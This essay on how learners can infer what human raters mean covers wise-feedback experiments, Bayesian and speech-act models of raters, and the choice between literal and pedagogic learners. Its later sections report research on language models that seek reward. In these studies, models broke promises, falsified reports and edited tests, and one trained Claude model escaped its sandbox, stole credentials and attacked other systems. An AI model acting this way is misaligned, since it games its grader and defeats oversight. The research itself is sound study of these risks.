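In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a teacher states the expectation to the pupil. They studied Black pupils with White teachers, because these pupils may wonder whether criticism reflects a high standard or prejudice.

In their first study, 44 seventh-graders, half of them Black and half White, wrote an essay about a personal hero. Their teachers wrote criticism on the drafts as usual. The researchers then attached one of two notes to each draft. The teachers had handwritten the notes earlier, without knowing which pupils would get which. One note gave the reason for the comments as "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Pupils could choose whether to revise.

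| Pupils who revised | High-expectations note | Neutral note |
|---|---|---|
| Black pupils | 7 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| White pupils | 9 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Yeager and colleagues emphasise figures of 71% and 17% for Black pupils, adjusted for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft. The unadjusted difference is four pupils, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. The effect was statistically significant only for Black pupils, but the effects on the two groups did not differ significantly, so the study isn't good evidence that the note helps Black pupils more.

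The second study makes chance a less convincing explanation. Another 44 pupils had to revise their essays, and 35 did. Black pupils who got the high-expectations note averaged 11.9 points out of 15 on the revision, compared with 9.5 for those who got the neutral note. Independent markers who didn't know the pupils' names or race also scored the first group higher. White pupils averaged 12.2 and 11.3, which was not a significant difference. Pupils of both races made more of the corrections their teachers had suggested, about 5.5 with the high-expectations note and 2.2 without it.

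The note combines a standard ("I have very high expectations") with a forecast ("you can reach them"). Geoffrey Cohen and others had earlier tested these parts separately on college students. Among Black students and others who face negative stereotypes, neither part worked alone, but the combination increased motivation. A high standard alone may leave a student worrying about failure, while "you can do better" alone may suggest that the teacher would be content with mediocre work. Opening the criticism with general praise didn't help Black students.

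Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2017), in *Loss of Institutional Trust Among Racial and Ethnic Minority Adolescents*, later reported that the note also improved Black pupils' discipline records in the following year and their enrolment in four-year colleges. These were the same 88 pupils, so the result isn't an independent replication. Such an effect from one handwritten sentence would be remarkable, and the sample is too small to establish it.

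*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) describes a test with 94 undergraduates that did not reproduce the earlier benefits. The students already trusted their university and instructors, so the note may have had little mistrust to remove. That would fit Yeager and colleagues' theory, but the result would also be expected if the original effect was much smaller than it seemed.

In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) call the benefits potentially "transformative", but say the existing evidence comes from laboratories and small field experiments. They piloted a course on the method, starting with 36 teachers. The pilot measured the teachers' confidence and understanding, so it can't show whether pupils learned more.

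### What ratings alone can reveal

A belief about how the learner will continue is the easiest of these expectations to detect from ratings, provided that the rater saw everything in the clips. Detecting it takes more than a single thumbs-up. If two people disagree about clips that end in different places but agree about clips that end in the same place, they probably share a goal but expect different things to happen after the clips end.

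A developer can't tell from immediate ratings whether advice will disappoint, and can't correct the ratings by lowering them all by the same amount. In Liang and colleagues' study, people's first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight were correlated with the value of their decisions, but their first ratings of the other chatbot were not significantly correlated with it. Training had changed how closely the same five-point rating was related to that value, so the developer would have to show people the outcome and ask again. Likewise, a rater who has seen only a log needs to see the missing work.

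A score doesn't show what standard the rater has set for the next attempt. In Yeager and colleagues' experiments, first drafts had similar marks whichever note the pupil received, and pupils could learn what the teacher expected only from the note's wording. If scores for the same work keep falling, the rater's standard may have risen, but the rater could also be tired or have seen better work elsewhere. It would be simpler to ask the rater, "Would you give this answer the same rating if you got it again next week?"

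## How a learner can infer what a rater meant

Nobody can ask a rater about every click, so a learner that needs to know what a click meant usually has to work it out. The general method has two steps. The developer first estimates how often a rater with a given aim would send each signal. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the signal to the rater's aim and the quality of the work:

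P(quality, aim | signal) ∝ P(signal | quality, aim) × P(quality) × P(aim)

The action-signalling learner, which uses treats and scoldings as evidence about the right action, already works roughly like this, but it assumes that all teachers have the same aim.

### One thumbs-up, two kinds of rater

Suppose half of a chatbot's drafts are right and half are wrong. A strict evaluator gives a thumbs-up to 90% of the right drafts and 10% of the wrong ones. An encourager gives a thumbs-up to 95% of the right drafts and 60% of the wrong ones. Both raters give the remaining drafts a thumbs-down.

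| Who clicked | Chance the draft is right after a thumbs-up | Chance the draft is wrong after a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Strict evaluator | 90% | 90% |
| Encourager | 61% | 89% |
| Either, equally likely | 73% | 90% |

For the encourager's thumbs-up, the calculation is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 61%. If the learner doesn't know who clicked, it averages the two raters' habits, which gives 0.925 / (0.925 + 0.35) = 73%.

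A thumbs-down from either rater is strong evidence that the draft is wrong, because even an encourager hardly ever rejects a right draft. A thumbs-up also raises the chance that the unknown rater is an encourager from 50% to 61%, and a thumbs-down lowers it to 31%.

A learner that only counts clicks can't account for the kind of rater who gave them. A draft that two encouragers independently approve is 71% likely to be right, while a draft that one strict evaluator approves is 90% likely to be right. The learner would still favour the first draft because it has more approvals. It would take independent approvals from five encouragers to match one from the strict evaluator.

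### Feedback as a choice between options

The percentages above are invented, and a developer needs some principled way to get real ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, C. A grounding function, ψ, translates each option into something the robot could do. People then tend to choose the options that translate into better behaviour:

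P(c* | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

Here c* is the option the person chose, and the sum runs over every option c in C. The function r scores behaviour by what the person really wants, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer which r best explains the choices it has seen. If the options are two answers and β is 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

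The formula is more useful when the options are less obvious. When someone switches off a robot, they choose to make it stay where it is instead of letting it carry on. The robot can infer that staying still was better than what it was about to do, even if the person didn't mean to teach it anything. Jeon and colleagues say that people "leak" information of this kind all the time.

For ratings, they treat a reward as a choice of what the robot did and a punishment as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. If a reply is worth 6 and the user expected 5, the chance of a thumbs-up is 73% at β = 1. If the user expected 8, the chance falls to 12%. This captures the moving baseline that COACH was built to handle.

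The method requires a developer to state what else the rater could have done. This is valuable, but the developer can get those options wrong, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, their rating model has two options, but a chatbot user can also choose not to click.

### Speakers and listeners who reason about each other

Linguists and psychologists have a similar tool for conversation. In rational speech act models, a listener works out what an utterance means by asking why the speaker chose it, and the speaker chooses it by predicting what a listener will make of it. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe three layers:

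- A literal listener considers only whether the utterance u is true in each state s: P_L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × truth(u, s), where truth is 1 or 0.
- A speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right state, minus a cost C(u) for effort: P_S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_L0(s | u) − C(u)]).
- A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker: P_L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × P_S(u | s).

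Suppose a table holds three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants to pick one out with a single word. On hearing "blue", the literal listener gives each blue object a 50% chance. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object, so with α = 1 and no costs they would say "blue" a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that fits only that object and would say "blue" half the time. The pragmatic listener therefore puts the chance of the blue square at 1/2 / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%.

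Jeon and colleagues describe their treatment of language as equivalent to these models. The reasoning is the same, but the goals can differ. A standard speaker wants the listener to form a correct belief, while the person in their model wants the robot to do the right thing.

To get an encourager, the speaker needs a second goal. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, studied people who had to tell someone how good their poem was. In the simplest version of their model, the speaker weighs being informative against making the poet feel good:

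U(u; s) = φ × ln P_L0(s | u) + (1 − φ) × E[V(s)] − C(u)

V(s) is how much the poet would like state s to be true, and E[V(s)] is the average of V(s) over a literal listener's beliefs after hearing u. The weight φ is 1 for a speaker who cares only about information and 0 for one who cares only about kindness.

Both raters in the thumbs-up example fit this formula. Suppose a literal listener takes a thumbs-up to mean that a draft is 90% likely to be right and a thumbs-down to mean that it is 10% likely. Suppose also that a right draft is worth 5 to its writer and a wrong one 0, with α = 1 and no costs. A rater with φ = 1 then approves 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones, like the strict evaluator. A rater with φ = 0.58 approves 95% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones, like the encourager.

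The listener in Yoon and colleagues' model infers the poem's quality and the speaker's kindness together. "It was amazing" could mean that the poem is excellent or that the speaker is being nice. "It was terrible" is much clearer, since a kind speaker is unlikely to say it. A thumbs-down is likewise clearer than a thumbs-up.

People also know that listeners look for kindness in their words. Yoon and colleagues' full model adds a third goal, appearing both kind and honest, which explains why people say things like "it wasn't bad". The full model predicted what people said better than versions with fewer goals. This awareness complicates reward learning, because a rater who knows that the learner discounts praise may start to praise more strongly.

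### Does feedback carry an intent that a learner can recover?

The argument for inferring intent has three premises: the rater means something by the feedback, the learner can work out what the rater meant, and acting on that meaning works better than taking the feedback literally.

There is good evidence that people intend their feedback to communicate something when they teach a dog or a robot in a game. The evidence is weaker for clicks on a chatbot, some of which may not be meant for anyone. Feedback may also reflect influences other than intent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a labelling session systematically distort the labels. If so, a learner that treats every change in the labels as a message will sometimes misinterpret the effects of tiredness.

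There is some encouraging evidence that learners can recover intent from words. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use the example of an expert teaching someone to forage for mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"). Which is better depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the learner will make before it gets more help:

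U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

An instruction is best when H = 1, because only the patch in front of the learner matters, but a description is better when H = 10, since nine-tenths of the weight is then on patches nobody has seen yet.

The horizon also affects what the learner should conclude. If the expert was thinking only of this patch, "take the spotted red one" means that this mushroom is better than the others here. If the expert was thinking further ahead, it suggests that red or spotted mushrooms are good in general. A learner that assumes the wrong horizon will draw the wrong conclusion. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the learner infer the horizon and the expert's values together. In an online experiment, the learner recovered people's values from what they said.

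That worked because the researchers had assumed a good deal about how speakers choose their words. Without such assumptions, the premise fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which is how they turn wants into actions. The planner includes all their biases. What a learner can observe is the resulting policy:

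π = p(R)

For any behaviour and any R, some planner would produce that behaviour from that R. The strict evaluator may want correct drafts and click accordingly. But the same clicks could come from someone who wants wrong drafts and always clicks against their own wishes, or from someone who wants nothing and clicks out of habit. More clicks would not show which explanation is right, because the proof already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

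Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't identify the sensible explanation by choosing the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so "the rater wants wrong drafts and clicks the opposite of what they want" is about as simple as the truth. They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than "the rater wants nothing", because it has to describe all of a person's biases in detail.

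They conclude that developers have to add "normative assumptions", for example that people mostly approve of what they want. They don't think this is hopeless, because people read each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

A learner can easily rule out a backwards rater in practice, but choosing between sensible explanations is much harder. For example, the encourager's clicks could come from someone who expects little and isn't being kind. If a right draft scores 2.2 and a wrong one −2.2 in Jeon and colleagues' rating model, a rater who expects a score of 0 and has β = 1 behaves like the strict evaluator. A rater who expects −2.9 and clicks less carefully, with β = 0.58, approves 95% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones, just as the encourager does.

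A thumbs-up makes the draft 61% likely to be right whether it comes from the encourager or the rater with low expectations, so the learner can judge the draft without knowing which of them clicked. But the learner's next step should depend on who clicked, because the encourager may know that the draft is wrong and want the learner to try again, while the rater with low expectations is content with it. The learner can't work out which rater it has from clicks on single drafts, however many it collects.

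### When the literal learner does better

The last premise is that inferring intent works better than taking feedback literally. In Sumers and colleagues' earlier chat experiment, a "pragmatic" program that made extra assumptions about what teachers meant nearly matched human learners. A "literal" version that used only the explicit sentiment did worse.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found the opposite with demonstrations. They distinguish a literal person, who simply does a task well, from a pedagogic person, who does it in a way that will teach the robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

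Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass, and thinks both answers equally likely. If the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass or the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone take the pavement, it lowers the chance that the grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3 if it assumes the person is literal, but to 0 if it assumes the person is pedagogic, since a pedagogic person would have used the grass.

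If each robot is wrong about the person, the literal one learns too little and the pedagogic one learns something that may be false. Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a goal. Write U(person, robot) for how well a pair does:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best possible partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person is trying to help the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person does. The last holds because the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person.

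So the literal robot has the better worst case, but it isn't always the better choice. Suppose the pedagogic robot scores 95 with pedagogic people and 60 with literal ones, while the literal robot scores 85 and 80. The pedagogic robot does better on average if more than two-thirds of people are pedagogic.

To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that 60 Mechanical Turk workers had given on a small grid. Each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, so the robot had eight possibilities to choose between. In half of the experiment, workers were told just to collect points. In the other half, they were told that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn that person's points as a bonus.

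As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who weren't teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were teaching. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the pedagogic robot's extra assumptions didn't help.

This is surprising, because the pedagogic model came from a study that had fitted it to the same kind of behaviour, and it worked well with simulated teachers. Part of the explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 30% behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But even at 90% the pedagogic robot would have been ahead, so real teachers must also differ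 from the model in ways nobody identified.

Milli and Dragan then gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people, in which they mix teaching with simply doing the task. The new model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot got no better at working out which tiles were safe. They point out that a model that predicts people's actions better can even make a robot worse at inferring what they want.

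Their example can be retold with nine drafts:

| | "Great" | "Fine" | "Poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drafts | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model of this rater, a third of right drafts and a third of wrong drafts get "fine". A learner that starts from even odds will conclude that a "fine" draft is 50% likely to be wrong. With a less accurate model, in which two-thirds of wrong drafts get "fine", the learner will conclude that such a draft is 67% likely to be wrong. This happens to be correct, because two of the three "fine" drafts were wrong.

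The accurate model does worse here only because the learner started from the wrong odds. Six of the nine drafts were wrong, and a learner that started from those odds would get 67% from the accurate model too. The example is therefore less worrying in principle, but developers seldom know the right starting odds, so they still have good reason to test a model of raters by how well it recovers what the raters wanted.

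Milli and Dragan's "literal" robot uses Bayes' rule to work out what a person wants, without assuming that the person is trying to teach. The nearest equivalent for ratings is a learner that treats everyone as a strict evaluator. Milli and Dragan's results are a reason to be wary of elaborate theories of what raters mean. They don't support maximising total reward, which the literal robot doesn't do and which mostly failed when people trained Fido.

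### Work with language models

Some recent studies apply these ideas to language models, but mostly to generating messages rather than learning from raters. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 system for the guessing game Wavelength. The system uses a language model to propose several clues, makes further calls to it to estimate how a listener would understand each one, and picks a clue by the rational speech act method.

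*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) fits Yoon and colleagues' cognitive model to the answers of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Telling a language model to be informative shifted its answers in the expected direction, and such instructions changed the language models' behaviour much more than they changed people's. Where a language model does the rating, as in OpenClaw-RL, a developer may be able to set the rater's aim by instruction, which would leave less to infer.

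Neither result shows that a chatbot trained on inferred intent is better than one trained on the raw ratings. In a fair test, raters would privately record what each click meant. Researchers would then train two copies of a model on the same clicks, one with the inference step and one without, and other people would judge the results.

### Explaining criticism away

A learner that is allowed to reinterpret feedback can also find reasons to dismiss criticism. Suppose some raters are grumblers, who reject 80% of right drafts and 90% of wrong ones. A chatbot treats it as certain that 95% of its drafts are right. It assigns a 10% probability to its rater being a grumbler and a 90% probability to the rater being a strict evaluator.

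The rater then gives a thumbs-down to three different drafts in a row. By Bayes' rule, the chatbot should assign a 95% probability to the rater being a grumbler, and still a 93% probability to each of the three drafts being right. This reasoning is valid, and if the chatbot's drafts really are that good, the conclusion is also correct.

The problem comes from the chatbot's initial certainty. If it had instead started with equal probabilities that 95% or only 20% of its drafts were right, then after the same three clicks it would assign an 89% probability to the lower rate. So a learner that reinterprets feedback has to keep some uncertainty about the quality of its own work, and preferably have some evidence about its raters that doesn't depend on its estimate of that quality.

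Discounting what others say is sometimes reasonable. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people trusted scientific findings less after learning that a private company had paid for them. It also cites work finding that people weigh an adviser's motives much as a rational speech act model predicts. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) starts from evidence that listeners rely less on an utterance when they hold certain beliefs about the speaker. But people also discount criticism they dislike, and a system trained to score well has a similar incentive if its own reading of the feedback determines its score.

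One safeguard would be to let the learner discount praise but take criticism at face value. In the original example, the learner would lose almost no accuracy, since a thumbs-down means nearly the same from both raters. It would lose more if there were many grumblers, or if users clicked thumbs-down to mean "now try it another way". For most chatbots the tradeoff seems worthwhile.

A robot should obey a command to stop, whatever it infers from it, and can learn from the command afterwards. In Jeon and colleagues' model, switching a robot off is only evidence that its plan was bad, so a robot that assumes people choose carelessly would give that evidence little weight.

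### Ways to make the inference easier

The most direct way to find out what a rater meant is to ask. The value of asking depends on what the learner will do with the answer. Suppose sending a right letter is worth 1 and sending a wrong one is worth −3, so that a letter is worth sending only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. After a thumbs-up from an unknown rater, the letter is 73% likely to be right, so the chatbot should hold it back. If the chatbot asks what kind of rater clicked, there is a 39% chance that the answer will be "a strict evaluator", in which case sending the letter is worth 0.6 on average. Asking is therefore worth about 0.24, and the chatbot should ask if interrupting the user does less harm than that.

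Someone who clicked out of kindness may also answer a follow-up question out of kindness, so the wording of the question matters. "Would you send this letter as it is?" is probably better than "Did you mean that?"

Jeon and colleagues suggest that a learner ask for whichever kind of feedback it expects to learn the most from. In their simulations on small grids, demonstrations worked best at first, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. A chatbot following this order would ask the user to write a sample paragraph before offering a choice between two drafts.

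Separate channels let raters show which kind of feedback they are giving. Thomaz's second mouse button did this for guidance, and a "keep trying" button might do it for encouragement. If encouragers used it and then rated drafts as strictly as everyone else, their thumbs-up would be worth 90% instead of 61%. But people have to understand what each button is for. The choice of channel is also informative. Jeon and colleagues note that someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it, which suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough.

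A developer can also learn each rater's habits, but not from approval rates alone. An encourager approves 77.5% of drafts when half are right, but so does a strict evaluator when 84% are right. The developer can distinguish them by mixing in a few drafts that are known to be wrong. One thumbs-up on such a draft raises the chance that the rater is an encourager from 50% to 86%, and a second raises it to 97%. Somebody still has to decide which drafts are wrong, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for tone.

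*PEBS* (2026) argues for calibrating raters individually, because a reward model trained on everybody's ratings together fits an average rater, who may not resemble any real one. It proposes adjusting for each rater but pulling the adjustments towards the group, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose raters on average approve 35% of wrong drafts, and the developer gives that average the weight of ten ratings. A rater who has approved 4 out of 5 wrong drafts gets an estimate of (4 + 3.5) / 15 = 50%. One who has approved 40 out of 50 has the same 80% approval rate but gets (40 + 3.5) / 60 = 73%, because there is more evidence about them.

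This suits lenient raters better than encouraging ones, whose generosity varies with the learner. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each response instead of fixing it for a rater or a situation. If two answers differ in reward by 1, the learner expects a rater to pick the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 55% at β = 0.2, so it infers less from the choice when β is lower. A lower β can account for careless or distracted choices, but not for kindness, which pushes ratings in one direction rather than making them more random.

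Whatever else a developer does, the learner can stay unsure what the rater meant. It can keep using the 73% estimate instead of treating it as a certain success, and avoid actions that would be disastrous under even one plausible reading of the feedback. This is the easiest remedy, and the only one that offers some protection against rater habits nobody has thought of. But it doesn't resolve the uncertainty, so a learner that is always unsure will be slow and hesitant.

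Developers who use ordinary reward models can get part of the benefit by not optimising too hard. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chatbots. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had optimised the model past the point where the reward model was reliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

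## What trained language models take their reward to mean

Developers can decide how a training program interprets a rating, but they don't directly decide what the trained model generalises from it. Suppose a model writes a function that sorts dates. The function passes three automatic tests, so the model gets a reward of 1, and training makes similar answers more likely. The reward is consistent with two lessons, "this is what my developers want" and "this is what the grader rewards", where the grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a test script or a reward model. The first lesson is close to the communicative reading of feedback and the second to the literal one.

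Both lessons lead to the same code as long as the tests check what the developers care about. They lead to different behavior when a test contains a mistake or when the model can edit the test file. The reward alone doesn't determine which lesson is right.

### Setting the grader against the developers

Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate the two lessons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here can be read as shorthand for information the model has absorbed and acts on.

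The obvious test is to write a prompt in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, gives an example from a late training version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. When GPT-5.5 recognised one and wrote its code the way the user wanted, it may have been following the user or guessing what the testers hoped to see.

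Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model itself by training it further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. A single invented fact wasn't enough. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

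So each set of documents described two parties who wanted opposite things, and a second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. For a feature f, such as single quotation marks instead of double ones, the measure is

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the developers don't − rate of f when the developers want f and the grader doesn't

If the first copy uses single quotes 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed the developers' preference would have a negative gap.

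The researchers tested three questions of coding style that have no right answer. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation against each other in pairs. They used 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, which were saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training.

On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over every other party grew as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authority. The grader's advantage clearly grew on two of the four main tests, but the results on the other two were mixed.

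Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because few people care which quotation marks a model uses. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
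|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the two parties' preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finished tasks made little difference. Its behavior changed much more after it saw documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, even though OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested only the copy that saw those documents might have concluded that the model was honest.

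A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Someone reading the models' reasoning might have missed the change, because the early and late versions mentioned graders about equally often, in 30 to 32% of transcripts, on tests designed to bring out such reasoning.

### How far to trust the o3 result

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the copy was trained to please. On three other tests, the copy trained to please the user still slightly favoured the grader. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the extra training may have been too weak to overcome this.

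Two models from Redwood Research, another safety group, provided a more independent check. Redwood had rewarded them for passing coding tests by any means, and both had learned to alter the test files. This training raised the grader's average advantage on one style choice from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less.

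The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, mostly short coding tasks, and versions without the safety training that released models get. Bronson Schoen, a co-author, argues in an online comment that safety training is also why Claude models behave better in such situations. The invented documents may have changed the models in ways beyond the intended beliefs, and one party's documents may have been more convincing than another's. That difference in persuasiveness could distort the size of a gap but not its growth between versions, since every version got the same documents.

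vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment as a course project with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear. That is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has it, but it is weak evidence against the o3 result. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that reliably affected behaviour, and they warn that a poor set-up could also produce a null result.

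The experiment also provides little direct evidence about human raters. The grader in the documents was a program that scored code automatically, and no copy learned anything about why a person might click thumbs-up.

### When the prompt permits the exploit

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, such as editing a test so that it always passes. A model can do this without seeking reward, because it can learn one trick without using any information about graders. But a model rewarded for a trick can generalize well beyond it.

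*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic, November 2025) reports that models that had earned rewards by hacking the company's real training environments also behaved worse in situations unlike those environments.

In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made such unauthorised attacks. However, the trained model looked well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when no misbehaviour would score well.

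This pattern fits "this is what the grader scores highly" better than "this is what my developers want". A model that had learned that its developers approve of cheating should also cheat when no grader is present. The model's written reasoning also supports the first reading, because it focused on satisfying the grader.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting. They told the model in its training prompt that the exploit was acceptable. The model still cheated and got the reward, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other situations.

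The wording of a prompt can change what a model learns from a reward, because it can change whether the rewarded action followed the request. If a user asks for working code and the model edits the tests, the model is rewarded for going against the request. If the prompt says "this is an exercise in finding flaws in our tests", the same edit does what the user asked. The reward then doesn't teach the model to separate what people ask for from what earns points. Højmark and colleagues explain this method of changing the prompt in much the same way, saying it narrows the difference between intended and rewarded behaviour.

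There are at least three other ways to explain it, and they need not exclude each other.

One possibility is that the model learns the bad behaviour as usual but ties it to the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They behaved well with no instruction or an ordinary one, but "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back. "You write insecure code" also did so to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. That last result looks more like an association with instructions about code than an understanding of why the bad code was acceptable. However, the models were trained on examples to imitate instead of rewards, so the result may not fully carry over to reinforcement learning.

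Another possibility is that the prompt leaves the model less to learn. Suppose the model exploits the tests 5% of the time without the prompt and 90% of the time with it. Training it to do so 99% of the time multiplies the odds by about 1,900 without the prompt, but by only 11 with it. A smaller change to the model should have fewer side effects, whatever the prompt means. An experiment could test this by comparing two prompts that raise the rate of cheating equally, one that permits the exploit and one that only describes how to do it. If the permission matters, the first should limit the spread of bad behaviour more.

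The third explanation is that the model learns something about itself. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues that bad behaviour seems to spread because the model infers what role it is playing. It cites work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to cheat on harmless tasks such as poetry also produced fantasies of dictatorship. It's hard to see why a lesson about developers or graders would produce such fantasies. A lesson like "I am the kind of assistant that cheats" could, and permission to cheat in the prompt would weaken that lesson.

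These explanations are hard to tell apart because, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, a reward provides even less information about motives than about actions. The paper also sees this as an opportunity, because developers might be able to shape the motive a model learns even when its environment rewards bad behaviour.

### Why varied training may favour the grader

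A habit of reasoning about the grader can become more common even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training favours that answer, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if answers with the trait tend to get more reward.

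Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader. Those answers pass the tests 80% of the time, and the rest pass 50% of the time. The average reward w̄ is then 0.56, and the covariance between the trait and reward is 0.048. If training favours answers in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises by 0.048/0.56, or 8.6 percentage points, to 28.6%. In experiments on language models trained with a common reinforcement learning method, such estimates closely tracked how traits actually changed.

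Teun van der Weij and others from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood present a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose each environment has its own trick for scoring well, while reasoning about the grader works in all of them. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Training consists of 20 updates, split evenly among the environments, and each update doubles the weight of whatever works in its environment. With one environment, both strategies double 20 times, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. With two, each trick doubles only 10 times while reasoning about the grader doubles 20 times, and they end up about equally common. With ten, each trick doubles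 twice, and reasoning about the grader ends up about 260 times as common as any of them.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same property. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety can make it dominate.

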